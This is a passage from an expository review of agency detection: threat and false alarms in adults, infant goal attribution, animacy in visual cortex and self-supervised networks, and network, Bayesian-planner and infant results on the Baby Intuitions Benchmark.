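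None of the threats made people significantly more likely to report an agent. In the five experiments with walkers or voices, people were biased towards saying that no agent was there, whether or not the researchers had tried to frighten them. They still reported an agent on 26.1% of the trials without one, but an unbiased person who was right about 70% of the time, roughly the average in these experiments, would do so on about 30%. People judging unclear evidence will make false alarms even if they are not hypersensitive.

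People were slightly biased towards "yes" only when judging the shapes. They saw intention in 55.1% of the clips where the shapes moved randomly, compared with 10.3% of the clips where they bounced mechanically. However, the randomly moving shapes never touched, so they may have seemed to be avoiding one another.

The threats were fairly weak. In one experiment, pictures of snakes and guns made people no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches. The basement worked better, raising average anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. But the voices in the noise spoke Dutch number words, which were unrelated to the basement, and a person afraid of what may be in the dark has no particular reason to hear them.

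Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, therefore made the supposed agents the threat. Their 199 participants spent five minutes exploring a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they noticed one of the "beings" said to live there, though there were none. The researchers told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but led both to expect the same number.

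The group expecting hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, compared with 3.08 times in the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060). A further test did not rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes the prediction. More anxious people pressed the button more often (a correlation of 0.24), but hearing imaginary creatures may have made them anxious.

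Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret. A hostile being is more likely to come close than a shy one, so people might reasonably have expected more encounters with hostile beings, although the researchers tried to prevent this.

### The claw that closed the box

Adults are more likely to blame an outside agent for a bad result in a game than to credit one with a good result. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, tested whether six-month-olds have a similar bias towards seeing agents behind bad events. They used a mechanical claw, to which infants do not normally attribute goals.

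Each infant watched a toy horse struggle to lift the lid of a clear box with a toy inside. Half the infants then saw a claw help the horse open the box, and the other half saw the claw push the lid shut. The claw then replaced the hand in a version of Woodward's test with two new toys. Infants who attributed a goal to the claw should have looked longer when it switched to the other toy.

Hamlin and Baron repeated the procedure with a third claw in place of the horse. The movements were much the same, but infants should not have thought that the third claw was trying to get anything.

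| What the claw did before the test | Claw takes the other toy | Claw takes the same toy | Infants who looked longer at the other toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the box on the horse | 4.95 s | 3.99 s | 16 of 20 |
| Opened the box with the horse | 3.91 s | 4.33 s | 9 of 20 |
| Shut the box on a third claw | 3.14 s | 3.39 s | 11 of 20 |
| Opened the box with a third claw | 3.93 s | 3.78 s | 9 of 20 |

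Infants therefore seemed to treat the claw as an agent only when it had thwarted the horse. Looking takes an infant almost no effort, so a low threshold for effortful action, like the rabbit's, cannot easily explain the result. The result looks more like a bias in what infants think the claw is.

However, the evidence is fragile. Hamlin and Baron first tested 16 infants in each group, then added four more after finding a significant effect in one group and a marginal difference between groups. They disclosed this, but adding infants after a promising result raises the risk of a false positive above the usual 5%. When they compared the two experiments directly, the difference between thwarting a horse and thwarting a claw was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

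Hamlin and Baron doubt that infants learn the bias from experience, because most of what adults do for babies is good, which should, if anything, teach them to see agents behind good events. But the relevant comparison is between the share of good events that people cause and the share of bad events that they cause. An infant might learn that many pleasant things, such as warmth and light, occur without anyone's help, while a parent's hand is usually what stops it from reaching a toy. Hamlin and Baron did not measure infants' experience of either kind of event.

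### Belief in gods and spirits

If false alarms encourage belief in gods and spirits, people who have more false alarms might be more likely to believe. Andersen's review found mixed results. In one study, religious and paranormal believers saw more faces that weren't there than sceptics did. In another, paranormal believers were better than sceptics at telling faces from houses. In a third, paranormal believers were more likely to see a walker among moving dots, but only when the number of distracting dots was low or moderate.

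Van Elk and colleagues (2016) ran five experiments and found a connection with religiosity in three of them. Reminding people of human beings helped them detect agents, but reminding them of supernatural beings did not. Maij and colleagues found no reliable connection with religious or paranormal belief among 130 of their participants, and Szymanek and colleagues found none in the virtual forest. Both groups of participants were mostly unreligious, which would make a connection harder to detect.

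Critics of the hypothesis also argue that people quickly ignore or correct false alarms, which seldom turn into lasting beliefs. Someone who takes a creaking floor for a burglar, for example, usually gets up, finds nobody there and goes back to bed. Barrett and Lanman (2008) replied that false alarms may strengthen and spread a culture's existing beliefs in spirits without having created them, as when a person who has heard of ghosts takes the creak for one.

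Maij and colleagues mention another possible reply, that Guthrie and Barrett may not have been trying to explain why some people are more religious than others. If everybody has the same device, differences in belief must have other causes. The null results would then not count against the hypothesis, but researchers would also lose one of the easiest ways to test it.

### Expectations instead of a device

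According to Szymanek and van Elk (2024), the rival accounts make agency detection depend on threat, ambiguity or prior beliefs. Andersen favours prior beliefs and denies that there is a dedicated device for detecting agents. He uses predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of what it senses and corrects its guesses when they fail. On this view, people see agents that aren't there when they strongly expect agents and the evidence is too poor to correct them.

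Bayes' rule shows why expectations matter more when the evidence is weak. Suppose two people are walking in a wood at dusk. One thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting somebody at a certain bend. The other has heard that the wood is haunted and puts the chance of meeting somebody or something there at 20%. Both see a dim shape that is twice as likely if someone is there as if nobody is. The first person's estimate rises to about 2% and the second's to 33%. In daylight, they would have seen clearly that the shape was a tree stump. If that evidence is 50 times as likely when nobody is there, the second person's estimate would have fallen from 20% to about 0.5%.

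*Agency detection in predictive minds* (Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2019) tested both parts of this explanation in a virtual environment that contained no agents. People reported more agents when the researchers led them to expect more or made the sensory evidence less reliable. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) describe research suggesting that the brain uses prior information to process biological motion.

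Andersen argues that religions supply such expectations by teaching people where to find spirits and under what conditions they may hear a god. Religious settings are also often dark or smoky, which makes it harder to see clearly. In Szymanek and colleagues' forest experiment, expectations seemed to influence what people imagined. Some in the hostile group described "predatory animals", while some in the neutral group described forest fairies. But too few people reported seeing a creature to show whether the instructions had changed their perception or only the stories they told afterwards.

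In defense of an inborn bias, Szymanek and colleagues point out that the finding that threat doesn't increase false alarms is evidence only against a device that threat switches on. A device that is always active would produce as many false alarms in a peaceful forest as in a frightening one. This reply fits badly with Maij and colleagues' finding that people tended to say "no", but someone listening for a word in a laboratory may behave differently from someone alone in a wood.

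Other replies try to combine the two accounts. Sasaki and Cohen (2019) argue for a mechanism that is specific to agents but adjusts to the surrounding culture. *Evolved priors for agent detection* (2019), another reply to Andersen, is about whether evolution has set some of the expectations in a predictive brain. A person might be born expecting agents to be common, or more common in dangerous places, and then adjust that expectation with experience.

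This compromise is hard to test in adults, who have good reason to expect people and animals after a lifetime among them. Szymanek and colleagues suggest studying the agents people miss as well as the ones they imagine. If expectations drive detection, people who expect few agents should miss some that are there. A bias that always favours detecting an agent would not produce this effect.

Newly hatched chicks respond to some animacy cues without any expectations from culture, but approaching a moving shape is different from mistaking a stump for a man. Although Hamlin and Baron's study of infants provides more direct evidence of an early bias, the finding needs to be tested in a larger study. The evidence so far therefore supports Andersen's account of what changes the number of false alarms in adults, but it does not show that people are born without a bias.

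### What a biased detector would show

If the hypothesis is true, an animal's threshold for detecting an agent depends on how much harm each kind of error would do it. An elephant has less to fear from a lion than a rabbit has from a fox. If a missed attack does 3 units of harm to the elephant and 100 to the rabbit, and a needless flight does 1 unit to either, the elephant should run when the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 4, and the rabbit when it exceeds 1 in 101. A predictor with nothing at stake would need no threshold until it had to make a decision.

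These thresholds do not make the category contingent. A hospital may want a more sensitive smoke alarm than a kitchen, but both alarms are for detecting fire. Similarly, the rabbit and the elephant could both be judging whether something is hunting them, with different thresholds. The argument from the consequences of error also requires that real predators exist, because otherwise every flight would be wasted.

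But the consequences of mistakes might also influence the category. A rabbit benefits from running from a falling branch as well as from a fox, so it might group the two together as dangers without having a concept of an agent. It might also react directly to sudden noises without considering what caused them. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from the bias alone. An experimenter would have to test what the rabbit expects next, such as whether the source of the noise will come round a fence after it.

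## The animate–inanimate division in visual cortex and in image-trained networks

People can mistake a coat on a fence for a man because of its shape, even though it does not move. They also recognise animals in still photographs, and part of their visual cortex responds differently to pictures of animals and pictures of objects. Artificial neural networks can learn from photographs too, but they have never had to escape a predator or find a mother. If they learn the same division as the brain, that division probably reflects how the world looks rather than the history or needs of particular animals.

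The animate–inanimate division appears in the ventral visual cortex, a region along the underside of the brain that helps people recognise what they see. Signals from the eyes first reach cells at the back of the brain that respond to simple features such as edges. The signals then pass forward to inferior temporal cortex, where some cells respond to whole objects or faces.

Neuroscientists study these later responses by comparing the patterns that different images produce. Suppose that a picture of a cat makes four cells fire at rates of 10, 2, 8 and 1, a picture of a dog at 9, 3, 7 and 2, and a picture of a hammer at 2, 9, 1 and 8. The difference between two patterns is

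dissimilarity = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between them. The result is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together perfectly and 2 if they are exact opposites. Here the cat and the dog score less than 0.01, and the cat and the hammer about 1.9. After comparing every pair, the researcher can place images with similar patterns close together and see which ones form groups, without saying in advance what the groups should be. The method also works across species, because it compares one table of dissimilarities with another and does not require matching cells.

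Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed the same 92 pictures to two monkeys and four people, recording from 674 individual cells in the monkeys and scanning the people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still and the people watched for colour changes in a small cross, so neither species had to sort the pictures.

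In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate ones. Animal faces grouped with human faces, though many look quite different. The two species differed most in how they represented an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that people had described as ambiguous. According to a summary by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, neither early visual cortex nor simple computer models of vision produced these groups.

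Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not label which pictures showed animals for their analysis, but they did choose the pictures. A set of only vehicles and buildings would have produced a different main division. Macaques and humans are also fairly close relatives and probably inherited much of their visual cortex from a common ancestor. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas*, a brain-scanning study, extends the finding to dogs, which are more distantly related to us. In both dogs and people, part of the cortex responded more consistently to animate images than to inanimate ones.

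### Size and other properties

Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size*, asked how animacy and size together affect responses in visual cortex. They scanned 15 people looking at 240 images, divided equally among big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects. Small things could fit in one or two hands, and big ones could support a person. Size made a difference only for objects, so the cortex had separate zones for big objects, small objects and animals of any size.

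Konkle and Caramazza link the zones to what people do with each kind of thing. People pick up small objects, use big ones as landmarks or supports, and interact socially with animals. If that is why the zones exist, the division depends partly on the viewer's needs, and a network that does nothing with objects should be less likely to develop it.

A larger test only partly supported the three zones. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, analysed scans of three people who had each seen 8,640 photographs of 720 kinds of thing. All three people showed a clear division between animate and inanimate things. But areas that responded more strongly to animals than to objects also responded more strongly to large animals than to small ones, and the supposed zone for small objects responded most strongly to small animals.

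Stoinski and colleagues also compared animacy with 14 other properties that people had rated, including naturalness, heaviness, resemblance to a human, and whether the thing can move. These properties tend to go together, so a brain area that responds to one will seem to respond to several. To separate their effects, the researchers calculated how much adding each property to a model improved its predictions of the brain's responses, averaged over all 16,384 possible combinations of the other 14.

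No property explained responses best in every area. In the areas best known for responding to faces and bodies, the ability to move explained considerably more than animacy did. A learner that tracks which things can move is already part of the way towards picking out agents. However, the ratings were of kinds of thing, and some kinds that can move, such as cars, are not agents. The result also comes from only three people, though each provided an unusually large amount of data.

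Research on monkeys has produced a simpler map. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (2020), Bao, She and colleagues used brain scans, recordings from cells and electrical stimulation to look for a general principle behind the areas that prefer faces, bodies and other categories. They used AlexNet, an artificial network trained to sort photographs into categories, to measure how objects differ in appearance. They fed it pictures of 51 objects from 24 angles each and extracted the main ways in which its responses varied, according to BSPL's seminar summary of the same title (2021).

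Two dimensions stood out, which *The spatial and temporal structure of visual object space* describes as stubby to spiky and animate to inanimate. On a map with these two axes, a face is stubby and animate, while an animal with its legs spread is spiky and animate. Different areas of monkey cortex corresponded to different parts of the map. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* found cells that prefer different parts of a similar map in the tree shrew, a small mammal that is not a primate.

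The "animate" dimension therefore came from a network that was trained only to label photographs and was never given the information that cats and beetles are both alive. The name can mislead, because the dimension describes differences in how things look, and researchers called it "animate" after seeing which objects fell at each end.

### Animate or animal-shaped?

Most things that look like animals are animals, so ordinary photographs can't show whether the cortex responds to looking like an animal or to being one. Bracci and colleagues (2019) separated the two with objects made to look like animals. For example, they compared a cow, a cow-shaped mug and an ordinary mug. In ventral cortex, the response to the cow-shaped mug resembled the response to the cow. People judging the objects grouped the cow-shaped mug with the ordinary mug, and so did networks trained on photographs.

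The cortex's response might be a fast initial classification that later processing corrects. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, tested the timing by recording electrical activity from the scalp. The earliest responses to animal-shaped objects were very similar to those for real animals. Responses that reflected what the objects really were came later and were weaker. This fits a fast detector for animal shapes followed by slower recognition that the object is, for example, a mug.

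The networks' lack of this bias is harder to explain. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to produce it by teaching networks to separate animate from inanimate things, making them rely more on shape than texture, and adding feedback connections and language, among other methods, but it appeared only after they trained networks explicitly on animal-shaped objects.

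People may have an inborn sensitivity to animal shapes that networks lack. But children grow up with teddy bears, picture books and cartoons, and adults often talk about a toy bear as if it were a real one. The experiment shows that suitable training can produce the bias in a network, so a similar upbringing might produce it in a person. Ordinary collections of photographs probably contain too few animal-shaped objects to produce the bias in networks trained on them.

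The visual cortex may distinguish animals from objects even when viewers cannot recognise them. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, altered photographs so that they kept some of their texture and rough form but viewers could no longer tell what they showed. These images still produced the whole large-scale pattern of responses to animacy and size. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* describes evidence that people can tell animals from objects better than chance when only simple or intermediate features remain. In monkeys, *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* found that shape similarity explained the responses of inferior temporal cells better than object category did.

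Agency seems to matter as well as appearance. Some animals produce a more "animate" response in ventral temporal cortex than others. To find out why, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, chose animals so that how easily an animal's appearance identifies it as an animal varied separately from how far people regard it as an agent. Each factor explained a separate part of the variation in the brain's response, and together they explained all of it.

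This is the best evidence that ventral cortex registers something about agency. But Thorat and colleagues used artificial networks to measure how easily an animal can be recognized as an animal from its appearance, and such networks miss the resemblance between a cow and a cow-shaped mug, to which the cortex responds strongly. Animals that people regard as more agentive also tend to look more human, so some of what the networks failed to explain might be appearance that they did not capture, such as a more human-like face.

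Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that objects that evoke similar patterns in inferior temporal cortex tend to seem similar to people. As the title indicates, people's judgements also went beyond those patterns. People judging similarity can use what they know about what objects are for, what they are made of and whether they are alive.

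### Infants and monkeys reared without faces

A division in adult cortex could have come from decades of looking at animals. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, looked for it much earlier by scanning awake infants. They showed pictures of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, crabs, towels and fences, and each picture grew larger on the screen to hold the infants' attention. They left out human faces because people may have specialised mechanisms for them.

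The researchers then calculated how closely the brain's responses matched an ideal division in which animate things are alike and inanimate things are alike. They did the same for big and small objects, in both cases after removing the effects of each picture's size, elongation, colour and compactness.

| Age | People in the analysis | Match with animate–inanimate division | Match with big–small division |
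|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 101 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Nine months | 44 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Adults | 17 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The animate–inanimate division was therefore present but weak at two months, and much stronger at nine. It does not appear in infants' looking behaviour until about ten months. The two-month-olds' responses to a rubber duck also resembled their responses to animals, as they did in older infants and adults. This again suggests that looking like an animal matters more than being alive, even for infants who have seen few toys.

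O'Doherty and colleagues chose the pictures partly because they produced strong and clearly separated responses in adults. This makes infants look more like adults than they might with randomly selected pictures, but it could not have created the division in the infants' responses. The pictures also differ in ways that the four controls do not cover, such as the texture of fur. The researchers leave open whether infants learn the division in their first weeks or are born with a cortex prepared to make it. By two months an infant has been awake for several hundred hours, so fast learning is quite possible.

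Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised macaques for about a year without letting them see a face. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later account by the experimenters, reports that carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, while screens hid the other monkeys. Brain scans afterwards showed no areas in inferior temporal cortex that responded preferentially to faces, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their response never became as strong as normal.

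Face areas in monkeys therefore seem to require experience of faces. The experiment does not show whether the division between animate and inanimate things also requires experience, because the monkeys had seen hands and bodies every day. Preventing a monkey from seeing anything animate would be almost impossible, since it can see its own limbs.

Monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer to look at them, according to *Face processing in animal models*, a review of such experiments. This fits the two-stage account of imprinting and face recognition if the inborn bias lies outside the cortex. The cortex could then be a general learner even though the animal as a whole is not.

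People blind from birth provide another test, because their cortex cannot have learned from images. O'Doherty and colleagues note that these people also have areas in ventral cortex that respond selectively to faces, and that experience can change these areas a great deal. Such areas can therefore develop without sight. Touch could supply information about the shape of a face, and connections with other parts of the brain could determine where the area forms, and neither explanation requires an inborn picture of a face.

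### Networks that learn without labels

AlexNet, the network in the monkey study, learned from images that people had labelled, so it could have learned the division between animals and objects from the labels. More recent experiments use self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained such a network on 1.2 million photographs with a method called Barlow Twins. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce

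loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²,

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across many photographs, between the i-th number for one copy and the j-th number for the other. The first part is small when both copies of a photograph produce the same numbers. The second is small when different numbers carry different information, and λ sets how much this matters. The network therefore learns to give every photograph its own description, and nothing in the formula mentions animals or any other category.

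Prince and colleagues then looked for units, the network's rough equivalent of brain cells, that responded mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In one late stage of the network, 35.7% of the units did so. In an untrained network, 14.6% did, but their preferences were much weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Switching off the trained network's face units made it worse at recognising some kinds of thing, while switching off its scene units affected quite different kinds.

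Faces and bodies are both animate, but this was not a test of the broader division. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) came closer to testing it. The study compared eight networks trained without labels to brain scans of 32 people, using 5,152 images of 40 types. Network units that preferred faces also responded more to animals than to big or small objects, as the face area of the human brain did. The units and the face area still preferred animals when the researchers made the images unrecognisable, as Long and colleagues had done.

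Across all 40 types of image, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with the response of the human face area. The correlation was still 0.59 without the face images, so the agreement was not only about faces. But four of the eight networks had face units that responded more to ordinary objects than to cartoon faces, and only one showed the opposite preference. Three networks responded more to objects than to a pair of eyes. The networks had apparently learned much of what real faces and animals look like without learning the simple patterns that make a drawing look like a face to a person.

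O'Doherty and colleagues found that networks trained with or without labels also matched responses in the visual cortex of two-month-olds better than an untrained network did. For adults, *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* reports that networks trained without labels match the brain about as well as networks trained with labels.

These results make it hard to argue that the division requires an evolved interest in animals. Animals share fur, curved outlines, legs and eyes, so a network that learns to encode photographs efficiently will tend to encode animals in similar ways. An evolved need to avoid predators may have made the division appear sooner in the brain or made it sharper, but a network without that evolutionary history can learn much of it.

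### Who chose the photographs?

Human choices still influence a network trained without labels. The photographs came from ImageNet, which people assembled from pictures that others had thought worth taking. Its categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Photographers usually center a dog in the picture and focus on it, which makes it easier to learn what dogs look like. The network's designers also decide which alterations to an image it must ignore, and so which differences between images matter.

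The choice of photographs affects what a network learns. The scene-preferring part of the human brain responds more to an empty room than to a collection of furniture, but four of Janini and Cichy's eight networks had scene units with the opposite preference. Only 0.2% of a sample of ImageNet photographs showed empty rooms, whereas infants see many walls, doors and ceilings.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image with a face in it before training a network. The network still developed units that preferred faces, though these were less specialised than usual, and it was still good at sorting faces and telling them apart. The monkeys raised without seeing faces developed no face areas, so networks and brains evidently depend on experience in different ways.

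The objection matters a good deal if the animate–inanimate division is prominent only because people collect so many pictures of animals, but less if the collection only exaggerates a real feature of the world. Infants, dogs and macaques do not learn to see from collections like ImageNet, and infants see people and their own hands every day. A fair test would train a network on video from cameras worn by infants, or on unselected footage from fixed cameras, and check whether animals still formed a group of their own. Researchers have already used video from an infant's point of view to train a network to match words with objects.

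These self-supervised networks also differ from a predictor in the full sense, because they learn to tell photographs apart and never have to predict what comes next. They can therefore ignore most of what makes animals worth distinguishing from objects, such as the way a cat changes direction when a mouse does.

### Appearance and goals

An observer could sort photographs perfectly into animate and inanimate things without knowing what a goal is. A sleeping cat and a cat stalking a bird are both animals, but only the stalking cat is pursuing a goal. Adults see the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film fight and chase, even though the triangles look nothing like animals. A network that sorted by appearance would group the triangles with objects and, if it shared the human bias toward animal appearance, a cow-shaped mug with cows.

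The human brain responds to motion as well as appearance, and may combine the two when it recognises an agent. Evidence from still images bears only on appearance. It suggests that many learners would come to separate things that look like animals from things that don't, and so gain a useful clue about which things are likely to have goals. To use that clue, they also need expectations about what such things will do, and experiments on networks shown moving agents test those expectations directly.

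## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark: do networks learn about agents from prediction?

Infant experiments measure whether infants look longer at an event that breaks an expectation. For a neural network, researchers measure prediction error instead. They train the network to predict the next frame of a video, or the next move of something in it, and then show it two events like those in the infant experiments. An observer who understood the agent would expect one event but not the other. The network passes if its error is larger for the unexpected event.

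Researchers call this error "surprise", though the word implies nothing about feelings. A common measure is

surprise = maxₜ mean (xₜ − x̂ₜ)²,

where xₜ is the real frame at moment t, x̂ₜ is the predicted frame, and the mean covers all the numbers that make up the picture. The maximum picks out the moment when the prediction was worst. If an agent crosses a room towards the wrong toy, most of its steps are easy to predict from the step before, so an average over the whole video could hide the error at the moment it turned. The network's score is the share of pairs in which the unexpected event produced the larger error, and guessing would give 50%.

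### Shapes on a grid

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into one set of tests. Each test begins with eight short videos in which an agent behaves consistently, and a ninth then shows either an expected or an unexpected event. The videos, similar to Heider and Simmel's film, show a grid from above, where the agent, a coloured shape without eyes or limbs, moves among other shapes.

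The preference task copies Woodward's experiment. An agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects switch places. A related task tests whether the observer ties a preference to a particular agent. Either the familiar agent or a new one goes to the object the familiar agent never chose, and only the familiar agent's choice should be surprising.

Other tasks involve obstacles. In one, barriers sometimes enclose the agent's usual object, which gives it a good reason to go to the other. The efficiency tasks are modelled on the experiment with the ball and the barrier. The agent goes round an obstacle, the obstacle disappears or moves, and the agent then either takes the efficient path or keeps to the old one. One version makes the two paths take the same time, so that a network cannot pass just by noticing which event lasts longer. Another compares this agent with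 one that made needless detours from the start, whose later detours should be less surprising.

The last task involves a tool. A green barrier surrounds an object, and the agent removes the barrier by taking a key to a lock. Later, the barrier is sometimes missing or out of the way, so the agent has no need to go to the key.

Before the tests, a network can learn from 28,000 background episodes, none of which shows an unexpected event. The elements of the tests appear in separate episodes. In some, for example, an agent consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it, and in others an agent goes round barriers to reach a single object. To pass the preference task, a network has to combine the two and predict that an agent will cross the grid to the object it prefers. In the background episodes with keys, the green barrier surrounds the agent, whereas in the tests it surrounds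 the object.

### Eleven-month-olds and the first networks

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested infants on the benchmark in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, whereas many AI benchmarks just assume that people would pass. They showed the videos to 11-month-olds at home over video calls. In the first experiment, with 24 infants in each of two tasks, infants looked longer when the agent switched to the other object and when it took a path that was no longer efficient.

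In a preregistered second experiment, the researchers repeated these tasks and added four more, with 47 to 49 infants in each. Infants again looked longer at the switch (p = 0.049) and at the inefficient path (p = 0.008). Their looking times did not differ reliably on the other four tasks.

These failures may have specific causes. The newcomer appeared only in the outcome that infants were supposed to expect, and its novelty may have held their attention. Infants had never handled anything that worked like the key. After watching an agent make needless detours, they did not clearly expect either more detours or a direct path. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that some of them may have kept a general expectation of efficiency, as Liu and Spelke's infants did when a new obstacle appeared. Still, the infants gave the benchmark's answer on only two of the six tasks, so a high score on all six shows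 agreement with the designers' idea of an agent, which goes beyond what these infants showed.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three small networks, two of them with fewer than a million parameters. Each compressed the eight familiarisation videos into a summary of the agent and used it to predict what would happen in the ninth. One predicted the next frame. The other two predicted the agent's next move, so their training data already specified which object was the agent.

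All three learned to predict efficient movement, scoring 93% to 99% when an obstacle had disappeared or moved. On the preference task, two scored about 48% because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26%, much worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to predict that the agent would return to the same place, although the background episodes showed agents following objects from place to place.

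Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks was from the infants' pattern of looking. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a dummy model with a surprise of zero on every task was closer, at 0.14. The dummy did well because it never distinguishes two events, and the infants' looking times did not differ reliably on four of the tasks. A model that passed every task would probably have looked very unlike an infant on this measure. The networks' failure on the preference task is better evidence that they differ from infants, since infants succeeded on that task twice.

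### What later models were given

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, tried a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. Its only input was the video, but to save memory it kept only the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. This gave the network a built-in tendency to attend to whatever moves, which in these videos is almost always the agent. They also trained it to predict the agent's position as well as the whole frame.

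The transformer scored about 81% on the preference task. It did almost as well after one familiarisation video as after eight. This makes sense because agents' preferences never change in the background episodes, so one choice is enough to predict the next.

Some of the transformer's other successes came from shortcuts. It scored 85% on the tool task, but its predicted pictures usually showed the key vanishing at the agent's first step, before the agent had picked it up. In the background episodes, the key was always beside the agent, so it did vanish at about that moment. The transformer also often predicted that the green barrier would disappear towards the end of the video, even if the agent had not used the key. When a newcomer replaced the familiar agent, 28% of the predicted pictures still showed the familiar agent.

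Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave their network more help. They turned every frame into a graph, using a file that comes with each video and lists what is on the grid. Each point in the graph recorded a thing's position, colour, shape and type, and the links between points recorded spatial relations, such as whether two things were next to each other. One of the types was "agent", so the network never had to work out which shape was the agent.

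The network that was given information about which shape was the agent was the first to do well with the newcomer (75%). It was also the best at distinguishing agents that had been efficient from those that had not (86%). But it scored 48.5% on the preference task, no better than guessing, so this information evidently did not lead it to predict that agents pursue objects rather than places.

A difference in the evidence between the two tasks may explain this odd combination. In the newcomer task, the objects move around during familiarisation, so only a preference for one object can explain the agent's choices. In the preference task, the objects stay in much the same places, so a preference for one place explains the choices equally well. Woo and colleagues explained three-month-olds' failures on Woodward's test in the same way. Like those infants, the graph network may succeed when the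 evidence is clear but have no bias towards objects to guide it when the evidence is ambiguous.

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead built the concept of an agent into a program. The program assumes that each agent has preferences among objects, chooses a goal based on them and plans a more or less efficient route to it. It uses inverse planning to learn only which objects a particular agent prefers and how efficient that agent is.

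A small calculation shows how much this structure achieves. Suppose that the program begins as if it had already seen the agent go once to a blue object and once to a red one, so that it favours neither. After n real visits to the blue object and none to the red, it predicts that the next visit will be to the blue one with probability

P(blue) = (1 + n) / (2 + n).

After eight visits to the blue object, the program gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will go there again. If the agent goes to the red object instead, the program has to move 0.9 of the probability from blue to red, but if the agent goes to the blue one again, the program moves only 0.1. For a new agent, each object starts at 0.5, so neither choice is more surprising. If barriers enclose the blue object, the program removes it from the list of possible goals, so the red object has a probability of 1 and a visit to it causes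 no surprise. The starting values are invented, but the program does measure surprise about goals this way, and this one rule covers three of the benchmark's tasks.

The table below gives each model's score. For the networks, this is calculated from the model's worst prediction. The last column shows whether 11-month-olds looked reliably longer at the unexpected event.

| Task | Early video network | Video transformer | Graph network | Bayesian planner | Infants |
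|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to the same object | 47.6% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% | Yes |
| A newcomer may prefer something else | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% | No |
| Barriers enclose the usual object | 74.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% | No |
| Agent takes an efficient path | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% | Yes |
| An agent that made needless detours may make more | 50.1% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% | No |
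| Agent uses a tool only when it needs to | 79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 98.5% | No |

The planner's scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Its input was an exact description of the grid, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant did about as well on a three-dimensional version after converting the images into such a description. They also built in the rules about movement, keys and locks. Finally, they used artificial examples to adjust how the program turned its surprise into a verdict. Bortoletto and colleagues did not compare their network with the planner because, in their view, these examples resembled the tests.

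The planner learned what a new agent wants from only eight examples, which fits the core knowledge view of how infants come to understand goals. The networks had never moved anything, yet they predicted efficient routes around rearranged barriers very well, which counts against the view that understanding goals depends on having pursued some. However, they had seen thousands of agents do similar things on the same kind of grid, so this is a mild test of that view. A harder test would train a network on flat grids and check whether it still predicted the most efficient route in a world with hills, for example.

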